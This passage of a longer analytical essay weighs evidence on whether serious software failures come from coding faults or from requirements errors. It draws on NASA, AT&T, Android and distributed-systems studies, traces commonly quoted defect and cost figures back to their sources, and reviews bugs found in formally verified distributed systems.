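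The objection is weaker when there is evidence from before the accident. Ariane 5's partners knew that the trajectory existed and agreed to leave it out of the requirements. The engineers on Mars Polar Lander had written the crucial sentence in one document and failed to copy it into the next. Both omissions can be found without hindsight. The Boeing 717's memory pattern and the F-22's trouble at the date line are more doubtful cases, because we don't know that anybody had reason to ask for the missing behaviour in advance.

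How much hindsight matters depends on what the classification is for. It is a serious problem when we ask whether better requirements work would have prevented an accident, because the answer depends on what people would have thought of. To judge whether a proof of the code would have prevented it, we only need to know whether the program complied with the written specification. A proof would miss a requirement absent from that specification, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Johnson and Holloway's argument therefore weakens claims about the benefits of requirements engineering more than it weakens the claim that proved code can fail.

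### A fair rule, and how well classifiers agree

To reach the same answer, two analysts would have to judge the program against the same documents, all written before the accident. They would classify any violation of those documents, or of the programming language's rules, as a coding fault and anything else as an error in stated intent, and note separately whether anybody could reasonably have foreseen it. If the accident required several errors, they would record all of them. They would also need a category for cases where the documents are lost or too vague to decide.

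The rule must also specify which level of document the software is judged against. The Ariane 5 unit complied with its own specification, so at that level the loss was due to an error in stated intent. But as Ladkin notes, other requirements for the rocket did describe the trajectory. Judged against those, the unit failed to do its job, and an analyst could fairly record a design error or a coding fault. When the question is what a proof would have caught, the right level is the specification the proof would have used, most likely the unit's own in this case.

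Johnson and Holloway state that poor agreement between analysts often undermines statistical surveys of this kind, but they give no measurement of it. They do compare two collections of bug reports, in which Boris Beizer attributed 8% of more than 16,000 reports to requirements and Otto Vinter attributed 24% of more than 1,000. Johnson and Holloway put the difference down to the classification schemes, since Beizer used several dozen categories and Vinter only nine. That may be right, but the reports came from different projects, so the bugs themselves may have differed.

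Prokop's list includes all five of Leveson's accidents, which allows a better comparison. Prokop has no category for requirements, and the closest one is for missing code.

| Accident | Leveson: wrong requirements? | Prokop: missing code? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes | No |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Yes | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | Yes | Yes |
| Milstar launch | Perhaps not | No |
| SOHO | Yes | Yes |

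Leveson attributes four of the five to requirements, and Prokop attributes two to missing code. If we count Leveson's "perhaps not" as a no, they agree on three of the five, or 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two people who answered at random, but said yes as often as Leveson and Prokop do, would agree 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is

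(0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.29.

That figure is low, though the two columns don't measure quite the same thing, and with so few accidents it is very unstable. Changing one of Prokop's five answers could move it as low as −0.36 or as high as 0.55.

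## A NASA mission, an AT&T system and web browsers: records in which coding faults lead

In some large records of software problems, coding faults caused more of the serious problems than wrong or missing requirements did. The most detailed of these records comes from a safety-critical NASA mission with more than two million lines of code. In *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill studied about 2,500 change requests that engineers filed over ten years because the software did not meet a requirement. Requirements faults and coding faults were both common overall, but coding faults caused 53% of the problems that appeared in orbit and almost half of the safety-critical ones.

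### What the mission's engineers recorded

Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012), in *Exploring the missing link*, give exact counts for the 1,257 requests whose repairs were complete.

| Root cause | Change requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements fault | 429 | 34.1% |
| Coding fault | 424 | 33.7% |
| Integration fault | 279 | 22.2% |
| Design fault | 69 | 5.5% |
| Other | 56 | 4.5% |

The project's analysts chose one root cause for each request from a fixed list. If a programmer wrote the wrong code because a requirement was missing, the analysts recorded a requirements fault. The 424 coding faults should therefore exclude errors that looked like bad code but came from the requirements. Such errors were a large part of what Lutz found on Voyager and Galileo.

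Requirements faults and coding faults are almost equally common in this table, but many of the requirements faults probably never reached the software. Engineers fixed 251 of the 429 by changing requirements documents alone. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova take this to suggest that engineers caught most of these faults before anyone wrote the code. Without those 251, requirements faults account for 18% of the remaining requests (178 of 1,006) and coding faults for 42%.

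The share of requirements faults on this mission fell after launch, while the shares of coding, design and integration faults rose. One would expect the requirements share to rise, because tests derived from a specification tend to miss its errors. One likely reason it fell is that the engineers also used analysis, which uncovered almost half of all the problems, while testing uncovered 38%. Testing did better than analysis only for coding faults, finding 50% of them against 39%.

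About 75 of the 2,500 problems (3%) appeared in orbit, so the 53% corresponds to about 40 coding faults. With so few cases, allowing for chance alone, the true share could be between about 42% and 64%. The 2012 paper repeats the 53%, but its smaller set has only 42 problems from orbit. No whole number of faults out of 42 gives 53%, even after rounding, so the percentage probably comes from the larger set.

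Safety-critical problems made up less than 9% of the requests. Coding faults caused about a third of all problems but almost half of the safety-critical ones. On Voyager and Galileo, by contrast, Lutz found that dangerous errors were more likely than other errors to start with inadequate requirements.

Part of this conflict probably comes from misread requirements, which Lutz counted as requirements errors. Under the later mission's rule, a coding error counted as a requirements error if the requirement was missing, but a simple misreading would probably have remained a coding fault. The later rule is better for judging what proofs could prevent, because an attempted proof can expose a misreading.

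The later studies by Lutz and Mikulski fit this mission better. Of 44 critical in-flight reports that led to a repair of flight software, they attributed 11 (25%) to missing requirements. Of the 42 problems from orbit in the 2012 paper, engineers repaired 28 by changing only code and its supporting files, and at least 11 (26%) by changing requirements documents. The measures differ, but both suggest that most repairs in space did not change the requirements.

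### Requirements that the change requests could miss

Each of the 2,500 requests is a report that the software failed to conform to some requirement. Some still involve missing requirements, because software can violate a general requirement when nobody has written the detailed one beneath it. But if no document at any level contained a requirement for a behaviour, engineers may have filed its absence as a feature request, and the study excluded feature requests.

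Coding faults caused about 40 of the 75 problems in orbit. Requirements faults caused at most about 25, because their share was lower in orbit than the overall 34%. About five unrecorded requirements faults would be enough to end the coding faults' majority, but at least 15 would be needed to make the two causes equal. That many is possible over ten years of operation, particularly since NASA missions keep discovering new requirements in flight.

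Some of the labels are also debatable. At least 92 of the 424 coding faults led to a change in a requirements document, usually along with the code. For 27 of them, engineers changed only the requirements. According to project staff, programmers had written this code as they went along, and somebody later updated the requirements to match it. In those cases the document was probably out of date and the code was what people wanted.

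The integration faults matter even more for proofs. Engineers fixed 199 of the 279 by changing only requirements documents, which on this mission included lists of commands and values that directly controlled what the software did. A proof of the code might well take these lists as given, as it might the adjustable parameters on Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. Together with the 429 requirements faults, these 199 make 628, or 50% of all the requests. Proofs of the code alone could therefore have missed half of the problems in the full record, although probably fewer than half of those in orbit.

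The data also exclude withdrawn requests, duplicates and operator errors. Operator errors made up only 2.8% of all requests, so leaving them out can't have changed the overall shares much, though some might have pointed to a false assumption about how people would use the software.

### AT&T's survey of its developers

Perry and Stieg worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. Their 1992 paper, *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, is based on a survey about one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. It was a later release, and about 15% to 20% of its code was new. When the project closed a problem report, the person then responsible for it received a questionnaire asking where the problem had started.

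Respondents attributed 4.9% of all reports to requirements, 10.6% to design and 18.2% to coding. Most of the other reports concerned the test laboratory, repeated an earlier report or turned out not to describe a fault. Of the 33.7% attributed to these three causes, about 15% involved requirements, 31% design and 54% coding.

Respondents had to judge whether a fault belonged to design or coding, and Perry and Stieg eventually merged the two categories. Requirements faults were easier to separate from both, because systems engineers wrote the requirements and developers did the rest. The more reliable result is therefore that about 85% of these faults arose after the requirements stage.

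About 68% of the questionnaires came back, and in those, coding led requirements by about 13 percentage points. For the two to be equal across all the reports, requirements would have had to lead by about 28 points in the missing 32%. Perry and Stieg knew of no reason for a large bias of this kind.

The researchers had more trouble with accuracy. Management insisted that the survey be voluntary and anonymous and did not let them check the answers. People filled in the questionnaires between one and nine months after fixing the problems, and some had to guess. The order of the options may also have affected the answers, because a respondent could stop at a general description before reaching a more exact one. The company tracked problems only from testing onwards, so the survey leaves out whatever people found while writing the requirements or the code.

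### Missing knowledge behind the code

Perry and Stieg then sent a second questionnaire asking for the underlying causes of the design and coding faults, and again about 68% came back. The most common answer was an incomplete or missing design (25.2%). Another 17.8% blamed a lack of knowledge, which the questionnaire described as not knowing that there was something one needed to know. Ambiguous designs accounted for 9.8%, missing or incomplete requirements for 5.4% and ambiguous requirements for 2.0%. In 20.5% of cases the respondents named no underlying cause, often because the fault was a simple slip.

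These answers show how much the result depends on how far back an analyst traces a fault. If the second survey's percentages apply to all the design and coding faults in the first, the share attributable to stated intent grows as follows.

| Faults attributed to stated intent | Share of requirements, design and coding faults |
|---|---|
| Requirements faults only | 15% |
| Also faults caused by missing or ambiguous requirements | 21% |
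| Also faults caused by lack of knowledge | 36% |
| Also faults caused by missing or ambiguous designs | 66% |

The 66% in the last row is too high for most purposes. A design describes how a program's parts work together. If the design is wrong, the program will usually violate a correct specification, and an attempt to prove the whole program correct would expose the mistake. But a team that proved each part only against that part's design document could miss it. The 66% is relevant to that kind of proof, while 21% is a better starting point for a proof of the whole program.

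Lack of knowledge is harder to classify because the survey doesn't distinguish between not knowing the code and not knowing how a telephone exchange behaves. A developer who didn't know how another part of the code worked would probably discover this while trying to prove the program correct. One who misunderstood the exchange could write the same false belief into both the code and the specification, and the proof would succeed.

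About half of the design and coding faults involved interfaces, meaning structures outside the part of the program that a developer was working on. Among the faults caused by missing or incomplete requirements, 80% did, which is consistent with the interface problems Lutz and Jolly described at NASA.

The survey recorded the effort needed to fix each fault, but not how much harm the fault could do. By Perry and Stieg's weights, a fault caused by missing or incomplete requirements took about seven days to fix on average, compared with about four for a fault with no underlying cause given. Requirements problems therefore took up more of the repair effort than their number suggests. Repair effort is a poor guide to danger, though, since a one-character slip in the code can be easy to correct and still bring down a telephone network.

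When asked what would have prevented the faults, respondents most often chose informal walk-throughs of how the parts of the application interact (24.5%). Formal requirements and formal interface specifications together received 16%. Perry and Stieg thought a general American bias against formal methods might have lowered this figure. Respondents tended to recommend the formal methods for faults that took longer to fix.

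### Memory errors in browsers and Android

The AT&T system was written in C, a language that lets a program read or write memory it should not access. Developers attributed only 3.5% of their design and coding faults to pitfalls of the language, such as misused pointers, although other categories also included some memory errors. By contrast, the Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, reported in 2020 that about 70% of its serious security flaws were memory errors.

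Typical memory errors include reading past the end of an array and using memory after the program has freed it. An attacker who finds one may be able to steal data or take control of the device. Memory errors break the rules of the language, so they count as coding faults.

The same errors were common in Android, Google's operating system for phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* page attributes more than 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities to them, as of about 2021. Google (2024) reported that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, as developers wrote more of their new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

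The share of memory errors could have fallen just because other flaws became more common. But if the number of other flaws stayed the same, the number of memory errors must have fallen by 90%. For every 100 vulnerabilities at the start, 76 were memory errors and 24 were other flaws. For memory errors to make up 24% of the new total, their number must have fallen from 76 to about 8.

This is the section's best evidence that machine-checked guarantees can prevent serious flaws on a large scale. The Rust compiler checks certain memory rules before a program can run, which amounts to a small proof about every program it accepts. Programmers don't have to specify that the program must not read past the end of an array, so they can't get that specification wrong.

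It also shows that the share of flaws caused by missing or wrong requirements can change. Suppose that 10 of the original 100 vulnerabilities had this cause and that their number stayed the same. Their share would have risen from 10% to about 32% because most of the memory errors had gone. Better proofs of code should also raise this share, so *q* measured before people adopt them will be too low afterwards. The Android figures don't give the actual number of requirements flaws, and the remaining vulnerabilities could include many other coding faults, such as a password check with its condition reversed.

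Safer languages can still allow memory errors. Rust lets programmers mark parts of a program as "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its checks. In 2025 Google found a memory error in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder that contains unsafe Rust. The error could have let an attacker run code remotely, but Google caught it before any public release. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a hardened memory allocator in Android would have stopped anybody from exploiting it. Unsafe blocks resemble the unproved parts of a verified program, because the guarantee depends on people having written them correctly.

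### Catastrophic failures in distributed systems

A vulnerability is a fault that somebody could exploit, and many never cause harm, whereas an outage is an actual failure. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. They sampled the failures at random from reports that developers had marked as serious, and two researchers examined each failure separately before agreeing on a verdict.

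In 48 of the 198 failures, all or most users lost normal access to the system or its data. The systems were supposed to survive the failure of individual machines, so outages of this size should have been very rare. Yuan and colleagues found that 92% of the 48 happened because the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it badly. Only 25% of the less severe failures involved bad error handling.

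Many of the mistakes were simple. One of the systems, HBase, splits a table into two when it grows too large. In one failure, the program removed the record of the old table, hit an error before it had created the new ones, logged the error and continued, and the data were lost. In another system, HDFS, a storage machine was meant to shut itself down if it was running the wrong version of the software. The programmer wrote the code so that any error triggered the shutdown, and a brief glitch in the central computer shut down every storage machine. In a third case, the code for handling an error contained little more than a note reading "TODO", and the failure disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines.

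Trivial mistakes like these caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. In another 23%, the error-handling code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the problem. Together these make up 58%, and most of them seem to be coding faults. It was clear without a more careful requirement, for example, that HBase should not lose a table while splitting it.

Ariane 5's specification demanded a shutdown after every exception. In HDFS, by contrast, the programmer intended a shutdown for one particular error but wrote code that triggered it for all errors.

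In the remaining 34%, which were more complex, the developers had not anticipated the situation. In one case, a client computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. HDFS accepted these reports and marked the blocks as beyond recovery, although the stored copies were fine, and all the other users lost access to them. The error was assuming that clients report corruption accurately. A proof that included this assumption could have succeeded. If all the complex cases were like this one, errors in stated intent would account for about a third of the catastrophic failures.

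Yuan and colleagues also built a simple tool, Aspirator, that looks for three of the trivial patterns in code. They ran it on nine distributed systems whose developers already used good bug-finding tools, and found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these. Plain coding faults had thus survived in heavily used software, in the code meant to limit the damage when something else goes wrong.

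The study can't provide a value for *q*. Its reports came from bug-tracking databases, but users more often take problems with settings to discussion forums, so Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common different types of fault are. Also, 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures came from HBase alone.

### Why accident collections look different

Accident collections record failures that led to harm, whereas bug databases record problems that somebody noticed because the software was not doing what it should. A tester who checks a program against a wrong specification may find nothing to report, as with the reverse-thrust software. Bug databases therefore probably undercount requirements errors, while accident collections omit coding faults that engineers fixed before they caused harm.

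Databases and browsers also deal mostly with other software, whose behaviour engineers can look up or test more easily than that of the valves, sensors, weather and people that control systems depend on. Their most basic requirements are fairly obvious too. A database should keep the data it stores, and a web page should not be able to take over the computer. Engineers can still make false assumptions, as they did about the clients of HDFS, but fewer of them concern the physical world.

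Security adds a further difference, because attackers look for faults. If only an extremely unusual input triggers a read past the end of an array, a factory's control system may never receive that input. But an attacker can construct it and put it on a web page for a browser to load. Coding faults that would have stayed dormant in a control system can therefore be among the most serious in a browser.

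None of this fully explains the NASA mission, whose software was safety-critical and did have to deal with the physical world. The severity of the failures probably matters here. Prokop's search of six decades of records found 55 incidents serious enough to include, while this one mission had about 75 problems in orbit within ten years. The spacecraft was still operating when Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova published their paper, so the 53% describes failures that it survived. Accident collections consist largely of the much rarer failures that ended a mission or killed somebody, and those could have a quite different mix of causes.

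## The percentages most often quoted, traced to their sources

Many engineers know the claim about requirements only as a number on a slide, such as 56% of defects or 100 times the cost. Most of these numbers are decades old, and people who repeat them seldom say what was counted.

### The 56% pie chart

In the best-known chart, 56% of bugs come from requirements, 27% from design, 7% from code and 10% from other causes. Gary Mogyorodi, a testing consultant, printed it in CrossTalk (2003), a defence software journal, and credited "a study by James Martin", a prolific author of books on computing. Mogyorodi gives no title, date or sample for the study, which other writers usually date to 1984. He adds that roughly half of the requirements bugs came from missing requirements and the rest from unclear or incorrect ones.

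A companion chart in Bender's *Improving Requirements Through Testing* (2003), also credited to Martin, attributes 82% of the effort of fixing bugs to requirements and 1% to code. Together, the two charts imply that the average requirements bug took about ten times as much effort to fix as the average coding bug. At AT&T, Perry and Stieg found a much smaller difference, with requirements bugs taking about seven days to fix and coding bugs about four.

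Leffingwell (1996), in *Calculating Your Return on Investment from More Effective Requirements Management*, took the 56% from a 1984 book chapter by Tavolato and Vincena, who were quoting the software consultant Tom DeMarco rather than Martin. Packt's textbook chapter *The Importance of the Requirements Stage* bases its own chart of where errors occur on statistics that DeMarco published in 1978. If those statistics include the 56%, DeMarco had the figure six years before Martin, who may have been repeating it.

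Mogyorodi, Bender and Leffingwell do not report how many projects DeMarco or Martin examined, what kind of software it was or what counted as a bug. All three were also promoting a remedy. Mogyorodi and Bender taught requirements-based testing, and Leffingwell's article recommends a requirements tool at $995 a person, plus training. They therefore had little reason to question the 56% figure, though that doesn't make it wrong.

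The 56% figure was still in use in 2016, when engineers on a system safety mailing list discussed how well proofs work in real projects. One of them had quoted 44%, probably HSE's figure for control systems. Tockey (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, asked for the source and offered 56%, citing only Mogyorodi's article. Derek Jones replied in the same thread that there is no reason to expect such percentages to fall within a narrow range, and that two projects can have the same number of requirements defects but very different percentages. For example, if two projects each have 70 requirements defects, but one has 30 coding defects and the other has 163, requirements account for 70% of defects in the first and 30% in the second.

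The 7% for code is the most surprising part of the chart. Leaving out "other", coding accounts for 8% of the bugs, compared with 54% in the AT&T survey. The share could be this low because the count started late or because misunderstandings were traced back to the requirements, but we can't tell without the original data.

Other figures vary widely. Leffingwell also cites a 1992 article by Sheldon and colleagues on a US Air Force project, where 41% of the errors were in requirements and 28% in logic design. These figures at least come from an identifiable project. Capers Jones (2021), in *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, puts requirements at about 20% of all defects. His data have problems too. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* found that every number in his table of American averages was the same in 2000, 2012 and 2013,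 which is unlikely if he measured a changing industry each time.

### Boehm's split between design and coding

Barry Boehm, who wrote influential early work on software costs, worked at TRW, an American aerospace and defence contractor. People often cite his mid-1970s work there as showing that 64% of errors were design errors and 36% were coding errors, but they usually don't describe the sample or define "design error".

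The split has no category for requirements. If "design" included wrong requirements, their share could be anything up to 64%; if it didn't, the split doesn't measure them. The boundary between design and coding is also uncertain, as it was in the AT&T survey.

### The Software Engineering Institute's 70%

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, published its figure in 2012 and repeated it the next year in a white paper, *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013). The paper reports that several studies of safety-critical systems show 70% of errors entering the software during requirements and architecture design. It adds that projects discover 80% of errors only at system integration or later.

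The 70% combines 35% for requirements and 35% for architecture, so quoting it as the share of requirements errors doubles the real figure. Architecture errors are design faults, and a proof of the whole program would expose many of them.

The white paper's sources for the 70% are Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, a 2002 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Dabney's 2003 NASA study of independent software checking, and a 2004 textbook by Galin. The paper does not explain how it got two shares of 35% from these sources.

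The NIST report, *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing*, examines what poor testing costs the economy. Its researchers surveyed 10 developers and 179 users of design software for the car and aerospace industries, and four developers and 98 users of financial software. The report is not a study of safety-critical systems, and it excludes the costs of failures in mission-critical software. It includes survey results on where bugs were introduced, but these can represent at most 14 developers. Several of its other tables, including one on the relative cost of repairing defects at each stage, are labeled "example only".

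Feiler and colleagues also cite a NASA study of requirements errors by type. In that study, 33% of the errors were missing requirements, 21% were incomplete, 24% were incorrect, and smaller shares were ambiguous, inconsistent or excessive. Missing and incomplete requirements add up to 54%, so more than half of the errors involved something that nobody had written down, which is close to Mogyorodi's "half".

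### A hundred times more to fix

People also often claim that a requirements error costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. The usual reasoning is that changing one sentence of a requirement is easy at first, but once the software exists, the same change may affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the claim to Boehm, who first reported the effect in 1976. Boehm's 1981 book combined data from large systems at IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs in a single chart. For large projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered, but Boehm drew a much flatter curve for small projects. None of the four sources published its data points, and for two of them it is unclear whether "cost" meant working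 time or money.

Later writers often quoted larger numbers. Leffingwell gives a ratio of 200 to 1. In the article's figures, a repair during coding costs 5 to 10 times as much as one during the requirements stage, and a repair during maintenance costs 20 times as much as one during coding. Together these imply a ratio of between 100 and 200, and Leffingwell quotes the top of that range. Mogyorodi gives a range of 40 to 1,000 times for software in use, and Feiler and colleagues write that late repairs can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much.

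Laurent Bossavit, a software developer, made this claim a main target of his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. A blog post about the book, *"The Leprechauns of Software Engineering" by Laurent Bossavit* (2015), quotes his complaint that the profession repeats as universal truth "a half-baked figure from a single project in a single business". In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (2016), he objects to weak citations that pass for empirical support. One example is a set of cost ratios from a popular textbook by Roger Pressman, which people quote as measurements although they belong to a worked example. Bossavit points out in *Rubric* that the passage introducing them begins with the word "Assume".

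Menzies and colleagues found the same problem in a NASA paper from 2004, which listed nine sets of cost ratios as the results of "studies". Only Boehm's came from real data on several projects. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one was an extrapolation from defect counts on a single project. The other two had no checkable source. In the wider literature, Menzies and colleagues identified nine sources based on real projects, including Boehm's original four, but most of the articles they found led back to Boehm's book or related work.

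### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on projects from 2006 to 2014. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method from the SEI in which developers log their working time in minutes and record where each defect arose and where they removed it. The researchers started with 212 projects and excluded 41 for having fewer than 30 defects, although their summary of the remaining 171 lists some with fewer.

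To estimate the time per defect, they divided the length of each review, inspection or test by the number of defects it removed. If a two-hour inspection removed six defects, they counted 20 minutes for each. They then grouped the defects by phase of origin and compared the times for removing them in later phases. For defects that arose in requirements, the times were as follows.

| Where developers removed the defect | Median time (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
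|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Defects that arose in planning were the only ones whose removal time increased significantly, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 minutes in unit testing.

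Requirements defects may still take longer to fix when they are found late, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The median time was two and a half times as long in integration testing as in a requirements review, and times varied so much that the analysis could have missed a real increase of that size. It could hardly have missed a hundredfold increase, which would have raised the median from 13 minutes to nearly 22 hours. The method of estimating times also tends to overstate how long late repairs take, because when a long test finds only one defect, the method assigns all of the test's time to that defect.

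The data end before delivery, so the study did not test the cost of repairs to software in use. Menzies and colleagues argue that the effect should have appeared anyway, because Boehm's curve for large projects already rises steeply before delivery. The study also did not account for the severity of defects. Two of its four authors worked for the SEI. The SEI had an interest in showing that its method works, but it had also published the claim of 300 to 1,000 three years earlier.

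### Whether large safety-critical systems differ

Defenders of the curve can reply that these were mostly small projects. The median project lasted about two months and added or changed about 4,200 lines of code, and the largest with a known figure came to about 88,000. The NASA mission that Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova studied had more than two million lines. The 171 projects included some in aviation and medicine, but these subgroups were too small to analyse separately.

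Menzies and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the effect may persist in high-assurance software, complex architectures and badly run projects, and that they have no evidence either way. They conclude only that the effect isn't a general law. The consultancy Construx (2023) defends the curve more strongly, maintaining that it applies to iterative projects as well as sequential ones. It says that removing requirements and architecture errors early saves 90% to 99% of rework costs, which implies that late repairs cost 10 to 100 times as much.

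The evidence from large systems is mixed. At workshops in the early 2000s, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported ratios of 117 and 137 for large projects, but without the underlying data. A study of a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code found that design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes to code and tests, and that costs rose slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the project dealing with the main architectural risks early.

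The cost of repairing an error is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is, as Mars Polar Lander's one-line fix illustrates. Even if late repairs do cost 100 times as much, we can't use that ratio to estimate *q*, the share of serious failures caused by errors in stated intent.

### Surveys of failed projects

The Standish Group, a market research firm, is the usual source for the claim that requirements are the main reason software projects fail. According to Leffingwell, its 1994 survey covered more than 350 companies and 8,000 projects. It found that 31% of projects were cancelled and 53% cost an average of 189% of their estimates. Respondents most often blamed troubled projects on lack of user input (12.8% of responses), incomplete requirements (12.3%) and changing requirements (11.8%).

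These surveys measure whether a project finished and kept to its budget and schedule, not whether the software worked. A team could deliver faultless software two years late and count as a failure. The reverse-thrust software in Jackson's example, if delivered on time, could count as a success until an aircraft overran a runway. The explanations are also opinions about whole projects rather than findings from investigations of particular faults. And a requirement can change because the customer's needs changed, rather than because it was wrong.

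Project failures and software failures are easy to confuse. Leffingwell concludes from the survey that weak requirements work is "the leading cause of software failures". A reader quoted in McConnell's *Why Requirements Weren't More Prominent in Construx's Classic Mistakes Survey* had read that requirements cause up to 70% of project failures and more than 50% of errors. The first figure is a share of failed projects and the second is a share of errors, so they don't support each other.

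### How far each figure can be relied on

| Figure | Source | What was counted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% from requirements | Martin (1984) or DeMarco (1978), through Mogyorodi and Leffingwell | "Bugs", in unidentified projects | Very low: no known sample or definition |
| 82% of repair effort | Martin, through Bender | Effort spent fixing bugs | Very low, for the same reasons |
| 64% design, 36% coding | Boehm, mid-1970s | Errors at TRW | Gives no share for requirements |
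| 70% from requirements and architecture | SEI (2012), repeated by Feiler and colleagues | Errors by the phase in which they arose | Low: mixed sources, and only 35% is for requirements |
| 41% from requirements | Sheldon and colleagues (1992), through Leffingwell | Errors in one US Air Force project | Limited to that project |
| 20% from requirements | Capers Jones | All software defects | Low: related figures did not change in 13 years |
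| 100 times the cost | Boehm (1976, 1981) | Cost of repairs in large 1970s systems | Possible for some large projects, but not a general rule |
| No significant increase for requirements defects | Menzies and colleagues | Minutes per defect before delivery, in 171 projects | Good evidence against a hundredfold rise in small and medium projects; untested after delivery |
| 12.3% incomplete and 11.8% changing requirements | Standish Group (1994), through Leffingwell | Opinions on why projects ran into trouble | Not a measure of software failure |

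## Three proved distributed systems and the sixteen bugs found in them

None of these figures comes from proved software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched three proved systems for remaining bugs. In more than eight months they found 16, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved.

A distributed system runs on several computers, which often keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them fails. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying in agreement even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly. The three systems, all research prototypes, were:

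- *IronFleet*, which makes a group of servers behave like one. Its developers set out to prove that clients get the answers a single server would give if it handled requests one at a time, and that the servers keep making progress.
- *Verdi*, which does the same job with a protocol called Raft and also saves its work to disk, so that a crashed server can recover. The proof covers the answers, but not whether the servers keep responding.
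- *Chapar*, which stores values under names and gives a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect without its cause. For example, nobody should see a reply before the message it answers.

In each system, the proved part relies on a thin layer of unproved code to send and receive messages and write to disk. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, disrupted the network and disk, and checked whether each bug they found in one system also existed in the others.

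| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Code joining the proved part to the outside world | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Proof tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A message that arrived twice

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, on which every message arrives exactly once. But the joining code sent messages by UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this broke the guarantee:

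1. Client A stores "NA" under a name, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second name.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first message to the server that client C uses. The server applies it again, and "NA" overwrites "Request".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second name and "NA" under the first.

Client C sees the reply but not the request, which the proof was supposed to rule out. The server checked that everything an update depended on had already arrived, but an old update passes that check. In the first section's notation, the program satisfied *S*, but *W* was false. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as they had stated, and suggested fixes such as not using UDP.

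The other bugs in the joining code were similar. Verdi treated each read from the network as a whole request, and crashed when it got only part of one. It also treated any failure to open its saved data as a sign that there was none, so a temporary shortage of memory could make a recovering server silently ignore that data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

One of the 11 bugs was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved part. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function called itself so many times that the program ran out of memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

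IronFleet had no bugs of this kind. It had the fewest unproved components, and its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet. Verdi's developers had assumed this, and two of Verdi's crashes occurred because the assumption was false.

### A specification without "exactly once"

A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server may receive the same request twice. If the request is "add one to the counter" and the server carries out both, the total is wrong. IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests and ignored them, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification let a single operation move the counter to any value.

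IronFleet's code counted correctly, so nobody using it would have noticed the gap in the specification. The gap would matter if somebody later rewrote the code, and even more if an AI wrote a new program from the specification alone.

IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the gap, that their guarantee did not include "exactly once", and that the application could filter out repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. This is the only one of the 16 bugs that is clearly about a requirement, because the disagreement is over what the library's users are entitled to expect.

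The other specification bug was a mistake in a sample program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that anybody who saw the post "Uploaded" could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which was always true at that point.

### A crash that counted as a proof

IronFleet's proofs depended on Z3, a prover that the verifier Dafny ran in the background. The package that Fonseca and colleagues downloaded combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed whenever it started. Dafny then printed a summary that listed no errors, followed by a message that Z3 had crashed. IronFleet's build tool read only the summary, so it accepted every program and built an executable from each one, even a program with an obviously false assertion.

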